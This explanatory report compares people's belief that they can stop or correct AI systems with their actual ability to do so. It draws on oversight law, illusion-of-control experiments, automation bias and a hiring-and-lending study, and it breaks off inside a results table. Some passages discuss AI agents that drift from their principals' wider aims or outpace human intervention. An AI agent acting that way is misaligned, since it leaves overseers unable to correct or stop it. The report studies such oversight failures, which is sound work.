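# Perceived and Actual Human Control over AI, and What Regulation Does to Each

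## What is the difference between having control over AI and believing that we have it?

Human control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can notice when an AI system goes wrong and correct or stop it. Much AI regulation depends on this control. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires people to oversee AI systems in high-risk uses to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026). People can believe that somebody is able to stop a system when nobody is, or doubt a safeguard that works. A rule can change how much control people have, how much they believe they have, both or neither.

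An AI agent is an AI system that carries out many steps with software tools, with little human input between them. Agents are harder to control because they give people few natural moments to step in. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes streams of minor actions whose harm can become visible only once they have added up. A person who checked every action would lose most of the benefit of using an agent.

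### Actual control, perceived control, and whose they are

Actual control is how reliably people can notice, correct or stop an AI system's behaviour under real working conditions. Perceived control is what a given person or group believes about how reliably people can do this.

Actual control depends on what people can do under real working conditions. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people who must intervene need enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable means of stopping the activity. They can lose any of these while keeping their formal authority. For example, an organisation may have the right to shut a system down and a working switch, but be unable to use it in practice because it has no acceptable way to run essential services afterwards. Limits on what a system may access, automatic monitoring and a response procedure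 that staff have tested can all add to actual control without requiring a person to approve each action.

In human oversight, an organisation assigns people, called overseers, to monitor an AI system and gives them the means to intervene. Gaube and colleagues judge how effective oversight is by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, a stricter test than whether an overseer has been assigned. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so, and so create an illusion of control.

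A claim that "humans" control a system is incomplete until it names the humans. Take a case that Gaube and colleagues work through, a hospital tool that marks suspected bleeding on head scans:

- The user is the radiologist, who can reject a mark on the scan in front of her.
- The overseer is a senior radiologist, who audits diagnoses and can spot a run of similar errors.
- The company that built the tool can retrain it or withdraw it.
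- The state can set conditions for its sale or forbid it.
- The public, patients included, has almost no direct control. It holds beliefs about everybody else's, and can act on them by complaining, voting or refusing treatment.

The radiologist may have nearly full control over one diagnosis but none over the next software version, while the company is in the opposite position. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that writing on oversight usually focuses on the professional who uses the system, and argues that this focus is misplaced. The radiologist's sense of control does not help a patient if it is mistaken.

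"Human control" also means different things to different groups. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer*, analysed 698 discussion threads from two Reddit communities that formed around AI agents early in 2026. In one, where people installed and ran agents, "human control" was about permissions, limits on execution and ways to undo an action. In the other, which followed a social network for agents, it was about legitimacy, trust and who was really speaking. The threads cover about a week of activity and a single analyst assigned the topics to themes, so the paper's percentages deserve little weight. Still, the two communities would expect different things from a rule that guaranteed "human control".

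### Meaningful human control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out the philosophical account that much later work builds on. It starts from the debate over autonomous weapons, in which many states and campaigners wanted humans to keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force, but policy-makers and engineers had no detailed theory of what that meant. Having a human "in the loop" was clearly too weak, since that human might only have to press a button whenever a light goes on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that a person controls an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. From this they derived two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

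**Tracking** requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans and to the relevant facts around it. This means that if the reasons or the facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently in the matching way. For example, an image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies and got new pictures right, but it was relying on snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It labels a husky in snow as a wolf. A good record therefore does not establish tracking, although it does a lot to make people feel that they control a system.

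The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Everyone involved could sincerely report that the weapon is under control, but the condition is not met because no single person has both kinds of understanding.

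The account does not require a human to be close to the action in time or space, and the reasons that the system tracks may belong to a designer or a legislator. For example, an automated car should follow traffic law even when its driver would prefer otherwise. Meaningful human control also does not make a system good. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, because the unlawful attack suits her, the weapon satisfies both conditions and she is culpable.

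Agents make tracking harder. Baum and colleagues describe an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and handles dozens of messages an hour. Following earlier work, they distinguish proximal reasons, which are close to a single action (send this draft, book this meeting), from distal reasons, such as a commitment to keep unpublished work confidential. An agent could respond correctly to every proximal reason and still drift away from the distal ones. They conclude that people have to exercise much of their control beforehand, by writing down rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must hand a matter back, and must then revise these after inspecting what the agent did. This is a philosophical argument, so it does not establish how often such drafting succeeds.

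The harder problem is deciding which reasons are "relevant". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who agree on the tracking condition can disagree about whether a system meets it, because they disagree about whose reasons should count. *Meaningful human control* (2021), a later paper on building the idea into AI systems, keeps the same wording and requires a system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". This requirement is reasonable but hard to measure.

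### The gap between belief and fact

Let A be the chance that an intervention succeeds when people need it, and let P be their estimate of that chance. The gap, P − A, is positive when people are overconfident, negative when they are underconfident and zero when they are right. A captures only part of meaningful human control, because it leaves out whether the intervention was wise and who answers for it, but an organisation can estimate it, for example by running drills. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) suggests measuring human reviewers in a similar way, by planting known errors in the work they review and counting how many they catch.

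In a hypothetical company, an AI agent pays invoices. Managers believe that the procedure for stopping the agent works 95% of the time. In drills it works 70% of the time, 25 percentage points less than they believe, and every failure happens because staff notice the trouble too late.

Now suppose a regulator requires a visible stop button. Everyone can see the button, so P rises to 99%, but A stays at 70% because nobody notices a bad payment any sooner. Suppose instead that the regulator requires the company to hold regular drills and publish the results. The drills show where the delay arises, and poor published results give the company a reason to fix it, so A rises to 90%. Managers can read the same results, so P settles at 90% too.

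| | P | A | P − A | Failures people expect in 100 emergencies | Failures that occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 95% | 70% | 25 points | 5 | 30 |
| Visible stop button | 99% | 70% | 29 points | 1 | 30 |
| Drills with public results | 90% | 90% | 0 | 10 | 10 |

In a survey of confidence, the button would rank first and the drills last. The gap between perceived control (P) and actual control (A) can also mislead on its own. If the company published its 70% figure and repaired nothing, P would fall to 70% and the gap would close, but there would still be 30 failures. Anyone judging the rule therefore needs to know both A and P − A.

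A measured value of A is also less exact than an invented one. If a company succeeds in 14 of 20 drills, its observed success rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 46% to 88%. Drills also cover only the failures that somebody thought of. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises the same problem with kill switches triggered by certain events, because someone has to anticipate and specify those events in advance. It adds that agents may act at a speed and scale that people cannot follow. So A is probably higher for rehearsed failures than for others, and a single figure for a whole system hides the difference.

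Researchers have begun to measure how much control people believe they have alongside how those same people behave. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 24 drivers in a simulator with partly automated steering. In every automated trial, the car silently steered towards a motorcycle, and only the driver could prevent the crash. The researchers timed the drivers' reactions and afterwards asked them to rate, from 1 to 10, whether they had had sufficient control. Slower reactions tended to go with higher ratings (a standardised slope of 0.24, p = 0.01), the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

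The study gives little support for reading this as complacency. Drivers used two steering modes. In one, driver and automation turned the wheel together; in the other, the automation yielded whenever the driver applied force. With joint steering, drivers felt more control and reacted sooner, whereas complacency would have made them slower. The participants were students and researchers at one university, and George and colleagues present the results as preliminary evidence for their method. A rating of "sufficient control" is also not quite P, since it is not a probability. Still, the study gives a reason to doubt that a feeling of control can substitute for a measurement of it.

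### Four combinations of P and A

Perceived control (P) and actual control (A) are both high when a radiologist reads each head scan before she looks at the software's marks, and overrules the marks that are wrong. She rightly believes that she can correct the tool.

Perceived control can be high while actual control is low. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) refers to documented cases of AI-assisted targeting in active conflict, in which officers approved the system's outputs in as little as twenty seconds, mostly to confirm a demographic characteristic. They neither examined nor understood how the system had classified the target. Someone who hears only that an officer approves every target will rate human control highly. These wartime cases cannot establish how well overseers do in general, which has to be measured.

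People can have a high degree of control over an AI but believe they have little. For example, clerks might distrust an AI scheduling tool and redo its work by hand, even though they can see and undo every entry it makes. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) calls this lack of trust "under-trust" and lists its effects as unnecessary effort, extra workload and worse performance by people and machine together.

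Perceived and actual control can both be low. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers a computer needs to run it, for anyone to download. The developer cannot recall the copies, and it knows this. Because this belief is accurate, people can at least plan for a system they cannot stop.

### Safety, trust and perceived control

Safety is about how much harm a system does, trust is a person's willingness to rely on the system, and perceived control is a belief about whether people could intervene. For example, someone may trust a lift with no idea whether anybody could stop it between floors.

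George and colleagues asked drivers separately about control, safety and trust, and the answers did not always rise and fall together. In trials where the car strayed further from the automation's planned path, drivers tended to report less control and more trust. That result comes from an exploratory analysis that did not correct for its many comparisons, so it may be due to chance. The same drivers felt better understood by the car when the wheel resisted them less, although the controller's settings never adapted to anyone.

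Trust is calibrated when it is high where a system is reliable and low where it is not. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement* draws on Okamura and Yamada's idea of calibration as a process in which users adjust their trust to the system's actual reliability. Kasneci and Kasneci describe how this process fails. Satisfactory use builds up day by day, severe failures are too rare to correct the impression it creates, and people come to rely on the system more than independent evidence would justify. They call this excess reliance "calibration debt". It resembles a positive P − A, but it concerns reliance on the system's output rather than the power to step in. Their article is a perspective piece and does not estimate the size of the debt.

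A rule can change any one of these without changing the others. A ban on one dangerous use can improve safety without giving anyone more power over the systems that remain. A certificate, an assessor's public statement that a system meets a stated standard, can raise trust in a system that has not changed. The stop button in the invented example raised only perceived control. More actual control does not necessarily make a system safer either, because overseers can use their power badly. Gaube and colleagues cite evidence that human oversight sometimes introduces errors and biases.

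### Kinds of rule

Different kinds of AI rules affect belief and control in different ways. Some require an organisation to assign overseers, which raises A only if those people have the information, time and means to act. Disclosure duties require a company to tell users or regulators something about a system, such as the fact that it is AI or the results of its tests. In certification, an assessor checks a system against a standard and announces the outcome, often with a label. In an audit, someone examines the system or the organisation that runs it, and the findings may stay private. Incident reporting requires companies to tell an authority when something has gone wrong, which can correct a P that is too high. Bans forbid a system or a use. Voluntary accords are promises by companies that no court will enforce. A company can also meet the wording of any binding rule without changing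 how the system behaves or how people supervise it. The invoice company, for example, would have complied fully with the stop-button rule even though staff would still have failed to stop the agent in 30 emergencies out of 100.

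## Why can people feel in control when they are not, and how does the feeling change what they do?

Psychologists have studied mistaken feelings of control since the 1970s, mostly with lotteries and gambling machines and more recently with software settings. The evidence suggests that a choice or a button can make people feel in control. It doesn't show that everyone who gets one will feel that way, though people often read it as if it did. A rule requiring a stop button on an AI system could therefore raise perceived control (P) above actual control (A), as it did in the invented invoice company, but we can't assume that it would.

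### Langer's lottery tickets

The psychologist Ellen Langer introduced the idea in *The Illusion of Control* (1975), defining the illusion as an expectation of personal success that is higher than the objective odds justify. She predicted that people would become overconfident in a game of chance if it had features normally found in games of skill, namely competition, choice, familiarity and involvement.

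In Langer's best-known experiment, office workers paid $1 for a lottery ticket, a card with a football player's picture on it. Twenty-seven chose their own card, and the experimenter handed the other 26 theirs. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back and asked the owners to name a price. People who had chosen their ticket asked for $8.67 on average, compared with $1.96 for people who had been handed one (Clark and Wohl, 2021, *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*).

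Another of Langer's experiments suggested that the illusion could lead people to turn down a better chance of winning. Some participants learned the three numbers on their lottery ticket one at a time over successive days, which kept them involved, while others learned all three at once. Everyone could then swap their ticket for one in a different lottery with obviously better odds. In the more involved group, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% in the other group.

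### Does choosing cause the illusion?

In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (2021), Klusowski, Small and Simmons conclude from 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants that Langer's finding is not robust. They write that they had expected it to be, and many textbooks treat it as established.

Their first objection is that a selling price does not measure how likely the seller thinks the ticket is to win. A woman who thinks her ticket is no more likely to win than any other might still ask $8.67 for it because she likes the player on it, or because she would hate to see it win after she had picked it and sold it.

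They also argue that the mistaken belief may come before the choice. Suppose 100 people each get one of three identical boxes, and one box holds a prize. Eighty of them correctly think that each box has a 33.3% chance. The other 20 have a hunch that the middle box has a 50% chance and the outer boxes 25% each. If people choose their own boxes, those 20 all take the middle one, and the average estimate people give for their own box is 36.7%. If a computer hands out the boxes at random, the 20 get the middle box a third of the time, and the average is 33.3%. The choosers therefore look about three percentage points more confident, even though choosing did not change what anyone believed.

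In the first nine experiments, which used lotteries and chocolates, people who chose were no more confident of a good result than people who did not. In one lottery, choosers rated their likelihood of winning at 5.49 on a nine-point scale and non-choosers at 5.45. To check that their measures could detect a difference, Klusowski and colleagues then ran a lottery in which choosing sometimes improved the odds. When all six numbers had the same 35% chance, both groups bet 18 cents of a 50-cent bonus. When the chances ranged from 10% to 60%, so that choosers could pick a good number, choosers bet 25 cents and non-choosers bet 20.

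Choosers did give higher estimates in four later experiments, which asked for the probability that a box would win. With three boxes, choosers averaged 35.6% and the other participants 32.1%, much like the gap in the example above. However, at least three quarters of participants in each experiment rated their own box at exactly the chance odds. In the last two experiments, some participants gave their estimates before anybody had a box. Of these, 33% in one experiment and 26% in the other rated some boxes above others, even though they had been told that the boxes were equal. People who had chosen did not rate their favourite box any higher than people who had yet to choose.

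In 1995, Kühberger, Perner and colleagues had already failed in four attempts to replicate Langer's finding and a related one, according to the blog post *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015). *The Deployment of Personal Luck* (Wohl and Enzle, 2002) gives Langer some support, because it found that having a choice in a game of chance made people feel luckier and think they were more likely to win.

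Clark and Wohl (the Wohl mentioned earlier) accept that choosing itself changes very little, but they suspect that Klusowski and colleagues have refuted a simplified version of Langer's account. Real lottery players pick birthdays, or avoid runs such as 1-2-3-4-5-6, because they already believe something false about those numbers. In their view, choice is one of several features that can strengthen an existing belief that the game is not pure chance. Klusowski and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test competition, familiarity or involvement, and their stakes were tiny.

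The 17 experiments are better evidence about choice than the original study of 53 office workers. A sizeable minority of participants held false beliefs throughout, so the experiments do not show that people judge their control accurately. They suggest that a stop button may have little effect on someone who doesn't already believe the system can be steered, and that it gives someone who does a way to act on that belief.

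### How a false belief survives

Clark and Wohl describe why gamblers often don't discover that a button has no effect on the result. Some slot machines have a "stopper" button that brakes the reels. The machine fixes the result when the reels start to spin, so the button cannot change it, but many gamblers who win after pressing it report a compelling sense of having caused the win.

One explanation from research on learning is that people are most likely to imagine a connection between their actions and an outcome when they act often and the outcome is usually good. Someone who approves each payment that a reliable AI agent proposes is in this position. A correct payment follows nearly every approval, but it would have been correct without the approval.

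A false sense of control can also help people. Breathing air with added carbon dioxide can make people with panic disorder very anxious. In one experiment that Clark and Wohl describe, researchers gave such patients a dial and told them it could lower the carbon dioxide. The dial had no effect on the air, yet patients who had it reported significantly less panic and anxiety. They did not have to infer that the dial worked, because the researchers had told them it did.

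### Placebo controls in software

A placebo control is a setting or button that appears to work but has no effect on what it is supposed to control. Facebook, for example, offered settings to restrict sharing to "Friends Only" but still shared the data with third-party apps that those friends used. This led to a lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement.

In another paper called *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) studied settings for social media feeds. People were more satisfied with a feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed did not do what they expected, they often blamed themselves, even if the control operated at random. Blaming themselves also lets people keep believing they are in control, because they then have no reason to doubt the settings.

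The effect on satisfaction was large, about one point on a seven-point scale. A team that included Vaccaro then tested it again with a more careful design. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, recruited from a panel that represents US households and analysed 762 participants, each of whom browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Hsu and colleagues assigned them at random to one of five versions:

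- a feed in chronological order with no setting;
- a feed in random order with no setting;
- a chronological feed with a slider that filtered posts by popularity;
- a chronological feed with an identical-looking slider that, once switched on, showed a random portion of the feed;
- a chronological feed with a button that only swapped the first two threads.

Afterwards, participants rated how satisfied and how in control they felt. The researchers could use these five versions to distinguish between four explanations for a placebo effect.

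| Explanation | Prediction | Result in the main experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations: people expect the slider to improve the feed and judge the feed accordingly | People who use either slider feel more in control and, as a result, more satisfied | Supported, but the effect was small |
| Clicking: people have learned to associate clicking with satisfaction | Clicking raises satisfaction, even with the swap button, but does not raise felt control | Not supported |
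| Sovereignty: people value being able to take control | A slider raises felt control and satisfaction even among people who never touch it | Not supported |
| Randomness: a shuffled feed has more variety | A shuffled feed satisfies people more than a chronological one | Not supported |

Average satisfaction hardly differed between the five versions. The largest gap, between the working slider and the shuffled feed with no setting, was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, with a 96% probability that the true figure was below 0.45. The placebo slider's average effect across everyone who had it was therefore smaller than 0.13 points.

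Only 28% of the people with the placebo slider used it. Among those who did, the estimated chance of feeling in control rose from 8% to 12%. The working slider did no better. The odds of feeling in control were multiplied by an estimated 1.5 with the placebo and 1.3 with the real slider, and the ranges around both estimates were wide and overlapping. People's sense of control was therefore almost no guide to whether the slider worked, though most of them did not feel in control with either.

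Participants chose whether to use the slider, and those who expected more from it were presumably more likely to try it, so comparing users with non-users needs some care. Hsu and colleagues adjusted for several differences between people but deliberately did not measure expectations, because asking about them can change them. Their result fits what Klusowski and colleagues found with boxes, where the belief led to the choice.

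Hsu and colleagues also tried to recover the larger effect by copying more of the original set-up. They analysed 123 people who browsed their own Twitter feeds, some with a slider labelled only "Popularity". Average satisfaction was about the same with the working slider as with no slider. In this group, people with a slider tended to feel more in control even if they left it alone, but they were no more satisfied. The researchers suggest that some of the 2018 effect may not have been a placebo effect. The original feed showed only ten posts at a time, so moving even a broken slider gave people something new to read.

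Hsu and colleagues removed 459 participants for low-quality answers, so the sample is less representative than its recruitment suggests, and how people react to a minute with a Twitter feed is weak evidence of how they would react to months with an AI system. Still, anyone who cites the 2018 result as proof that fake controls reliably satisfy people should cite the 2025 result too.

### Helping to train a system, and being satisfied with one

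Taking part in building a system may also change how people see it. In *How Mock Model Training Enhances User Perceptions of AI Systems*, Mahmood, Ajaykumar and Huang (2021) asked 35 people to label street images, supposedly to train four driving assistants, each with a different labelling task. In the most demanding task, participants drew a labelled box around everything they thought a driver should notice. Just over half (51%) said they would trust the assistant from that task most.

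Participants never saw any of the assistants drive. Yet compared with a ready-made assistant, their confidence that the assistant would recognise two kinds of sign outside the standard training categories was 18 percentage points higher after the most demanding task, and about 3 points lower after a task in which they drew boxes only around items the researchers had specified. Mahmood and colleagues read this as a sensible guess that careful and varied labels produce a better system, but it could also be misplaced confidence that comes from effort. The study cannot separate the two explanations, and it measured comfort and confidence in the assistants rather than felt control.

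People can also be pleased with an AI system without feeling in control of it. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 people, mostly students and frequent chatbot users. On five-point scales, their average satisfaction was 4.22 and their average sense of control was 3.33. The two scores came from different questions, and control from only one, so the size of the gap means little by itself. The correlation between them is more informative. It was only moderate (r = 0.32), so many satisfied users did not feel much in control.

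The survey also found that people who were comfortable telling the chatbot it was wrong tended to feel more in control (r = 0.30), as did people who often asked it to revise an answer (r = 0.22). Double-checking an answer before acting on it had almost no connection with felt control (r = 0.06), even though actual control begins with noticing an error. If the pattern holds more widely, a person could feel in control because she has a chatbot revise its answers, while rarely checking which ones need revision. These are correlations from a convenience sample, though, and Pyae did not observe anyone using a chatbot.

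### Privacy settings and disclosure

A false sense of control matters most if people act on it. The clearest experiments on this concern privacy. In *Misplaced Confidences* (2012), Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein distinguish between control over whether information is released, who gets access to it and how they use it. Most of the harm comes from access and use, but at the time people are deciding about release. The researchers predicted that people who felt in control of release would pay too little attention to access and use.

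In their first experiment, 132 students answered questions for what they believed was a new campus networking site. They could skip any question. One group learned that the site would publish every profile, and the other that it would publish a randomly selected half, which lowered the risk of answering but also gave students less control over publication. The group facing certain publication answered 80.8% of the intrusive questions, compared with only 61.5% in the other group.

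Publishing only half the profiles also halves the benefit of answering, so the second group might have cared less. Brandimarte and colleagues doubt this because both groups' answers to open questions were about the same length, and the gap between the groups was widest for the intrusive questions. A second experiment with 200 students confirmed that people felt less control when publication was uncertain. But people may dislike uncertainty itself, and the design does not fully separate that dislike from a loss of control.

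The second experiment also varied who would see the profiles. Students disclosed less when teaching staff, as well as other students, could read their profiles, but this effect was much smaller when publication was certain than when it was uncertain. Brandimarte and colleagues conclude that feeling in control of the release of information draws people's attention away from who can access it. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker, because the test that supports it only just reached the usual threshold (p < 0.05) and one of the printed results is inconsistent. The paper prints a p value of 0.052 for a t value of 0.864 with 98 degrees of freedom, but that t value gives a p value of about 0.39.

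A third experiment gave people more control over who could see their information. Carnegie Mellon University (2012) summarised the research as showing that users with more privacy controls share more sensitive information with larger and possibly riskier audiences.

The privacy settings in these experiments gave people real control over what they released. Their mistake was to assume that this control extended to the steps that followed. The same mistake is easy to make with AI. A manager who approves every instruction that staff give to an agent controls those instructions, but may have little control over what the agent does next.

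### Accepting an algorithm that one can adjust

A sense of control can also make people more willing to hand over a decision. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its output, even slightly. *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) cites this study among several that suggest people have no fixed dislike of algorithms and will often rely on one if they keep some influence over the decision.

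Schaap and colleagues ran three experiments, with 841 participants in total, to test how much control people would give up for a better result. In the first, 211 British adults imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income and chose between a human expert and an algorithm. Each offered a return of 3% or 21%, and either left the final decision to the investor or transferred the money automatically. On average across all versions, participants had no clear preference for the human (3.75 on a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral). Across the experiments, both control and the expected benefit affected people's choices, and people weighed them differently for investments than for dating.

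The experiments used imagined decisions but offered people real control, so they show that people value control, not that fake control deceives them. But if a small power to adjust an algorithm is enough to persuade people to use it, a company or a regulator could add that power and increase use of the system without improving its decisions. Whether that does harm depends on how good the algorithm was and whether people's adjustments improve it.

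### Do safety measures make people less careful?

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers respond to car safety rules by taking more risks, which offsets some of the protection. This is known as risk compensation or the Peltzman effect, and researchers have disputed its size ever since. Brandimarte and colleagues model their privacy experiments on it. They write that seat belts save lives, but fewer than the technology alone would suggest, and that belted drivers drive more recklessly, at the expense of pedestrians and cyclists. For this, they cite only research that supports an offset, and their own experiments did not involve driving.

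It matters whether riskier driving offsets some or all of a seat belt's benefit. Suppose that 100 crashes would injure 100 unbelted drivers, and that belts would prevent 40 of those injuries. If belted drivers take more risks and have 10% more crashes, 66 of them are injured rather than 60. They lose some of the benefit but are still much safer than they were without belts. Crashes would have to rise by 67% to cancel the benefit completely. Cyclists gain nothing from a driver's belt, so any increase in crashes leaves them worse off. Brandimarte and colleagues accept that belts save lives, which implies that the offset for drivers is partial.

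A placebo control is worse than a seat belt because it has no protective effect to offset the extra risk. If the stop button makes managers at the invoice company feel safer and they give the agent twice as many payments, there may be 200 emergencies instead of 100, and 60 failures instead of 30. If drills have instead raised actual control to 90%, the same expansion produces 20 failures, still fewer than the original 30. Risk compensation is therefore a reason to check that safety measures work, but only a weak reason to avoid effective ones.

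### How strong the psychological case is

For a useless safeguard to cause harm in this way, it has to make people feel more in control, and that feeling has to make them less careful. The evidence for the first step is modest. In the 17 experiments, choosing rarely created false confidence, and the placebo slider raised the chance of feeling in control by about four percentage points among those who used it. The second step has more support. Students in the privacy experiment answered 19 percentage points more of the intrusive questions when they felt in control of publication, though the experiment involved only one campus and a hypothetical website.

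Both steps probably depend on what people believed beforehand. A fake control is more dangerous where advertising or an official assurance has persuaded people that a system is manageable. None of these experiments involved people who supervise AI systems for a living. Those people have training that students lack, but they also have far more time to get used to a system that seldom fails.

Correcting the belief may not be enough to change the behaviour. Clark and Wohl describe how Williams and Connolly added the mathematics of gambling and material on problem gambling to a university statistics course. The students did better in the test at the end of term, but the course did not change how much they gambled.

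## Does putting a human in charge of an AI system give real control?

An overseer has real control only if she can tell an AI system's mistakes from its correct outputs, and most of the research so far suggests that people are bad at this. Some accept wrong advice, while others reject good advice and do worse than the machine would have done alone. A rule that requires an overseer can therefore raise perceived control (P) more than it raises actual control (A). But some overseers catch many errors, and their cases suggest what effective oversight requires.

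### What Article 14 asks of an overseer

Article 14 covers AI systems that the EU classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and lending. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong;
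- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely.

If a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two people must generally each confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires organisations using a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

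A developer can add buttons that let an overseer override or stop a system. It is harder to ensure that the overseer understands the system and resists automation bias, because both depend on the person. Knowing about the bias may not help the overseer much. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the machine.

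### Green's argument from 41 policies

Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight of algorithms used by governments. He uses "human oversight" to mean only a person's judgement when an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a defendant's risk score.

Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, as the EU's data protection law does. An agency can avoid such a rule by having a clerk approve every decision. Another 14 stress that staff may overrule the algorithm. The remaining seven say that human input must be "meaningful". None defines the word precisely, but together they suggest that the person must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh other information.

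Green argues that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He also argues that the policies do damage, because officials who assume oversight works will approve algorithms they should have rejected.

He supports the claim about people's abilities with experiments and with records from police forces and courts. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States, by contrast, often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining how an algorithm reached its result does not always help, and in some experiments it led people to trust wrong recommendations more.

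The police and the judges made opposite mistakes, which makes the problem harder to fix. Training both groups to be more sceptical of algorithms might have improved the police officers' decisions but made the judges' worse.

Green also gives a reason to expect human oversight to fail, drawn from older research on automation. Organisations usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which can be harder than making predictions themselves.

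Green's evidence is broad, but he selected studies to discuss rather than statistically combining all the available results, and many of the government tools he covers are risk scores much simpler than today's AI systems. He also mentions a child welfare office whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. His review gives governments reason not to assume that oversight works, but it doesn't show that oversight always fails.

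### What automation bias costs

Automation bias can do harm even when an AI system improves decisions overall. In a crossover study, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) had 40 clinicians look for torn knee ligaments on scans with and without AI assistance. The researchers attributed 45.5% of the errors in the AI-assisted round to automation bias, and clinicians at every level of expertise were susceptible (*Artificial Intelligence Suppression as a Strategy to Mitigate Artificial Intelligence Automation Bias*).

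The clinicians' average accuracy rose from 87.2% without the AI to 96.4% with it, so the 45.5% figure is less alarming than it sounds on its own. That is about 128 errors per 1,000 readings without the AI and 36 with it, and automation bias accounts for roughly 16 of the 36. The clinicians would have done even better if they had resisted the AI's mistakes.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington study, asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with an AI that had no racial preference, people chose equally qualified candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one racial group, people favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases.

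The 90% figure is a maximum rather than an average. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, point out that the study included no human resources professionals. Participants also had little reason to go against the AI's advice, because the candidates were equally qualified.

### The Joint Research Centre experiment

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service, ran a larger experiment with professionals, who followed the AI far less often. *Better together*, an article about the AI Act, describes one aim of human oversight as correcting AI bias to prevent discrimination, and the JRC experiment tested whether oversight achieves this.

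In the peer-reviewed paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also received a loan and decided how much to repay.

The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The discriminatory models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

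Finally, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in the two countries each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. They earned more if the applicant they chose did well. Of these, 460 had no AI, 474 had advice from a fair AI and 477 had advice from a discriminatory one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, a warning that overseers of real systems may never get.

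Two summaries of the results from the Commission's EU Policy Lab seem to disagree. *Fair decision-making* (2024) reports that the professionals "largely ignored AI advice". *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that they were "just as likely to follow" advice from a fair AI as from an unfair one, which readers could take to mean that they usually followed it.

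In the paper's experiment, professionals chose the applicant the AI graded higher only about 55% of the time, even when the two applicants' grades were as far apart as the experiment allowed. Tossing a coin would match the AI's choice 50% of the time. A group would reach 55% if it followed the advice in one decision out of ten and tossed a coin in the other nine. The 2024 summary is therefore more accurate about how often people followed the advice. The 2025 summary is right that fairness made no difference, since the professionals gave the fair AI's advice no more weight than the discriminatory AI's.

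Ignoring the advice cost them money. JRC (2025), the longer report on the same experiment, compares the applicants whom professionals chose with those whom the AI recommended:

| | Applicants chosen without AI | Chosen with fair AI | Recommended by fair AI | Chosen with discriminatory AI | Recommended by discriminatory AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loan repayment (points) | 109.1 | 107.2 | 114.9 | 109.8 | 119.8 |
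| Average sums completed | 59.1 | 59.9 | 61.2 | 59.9 | 64.8 |

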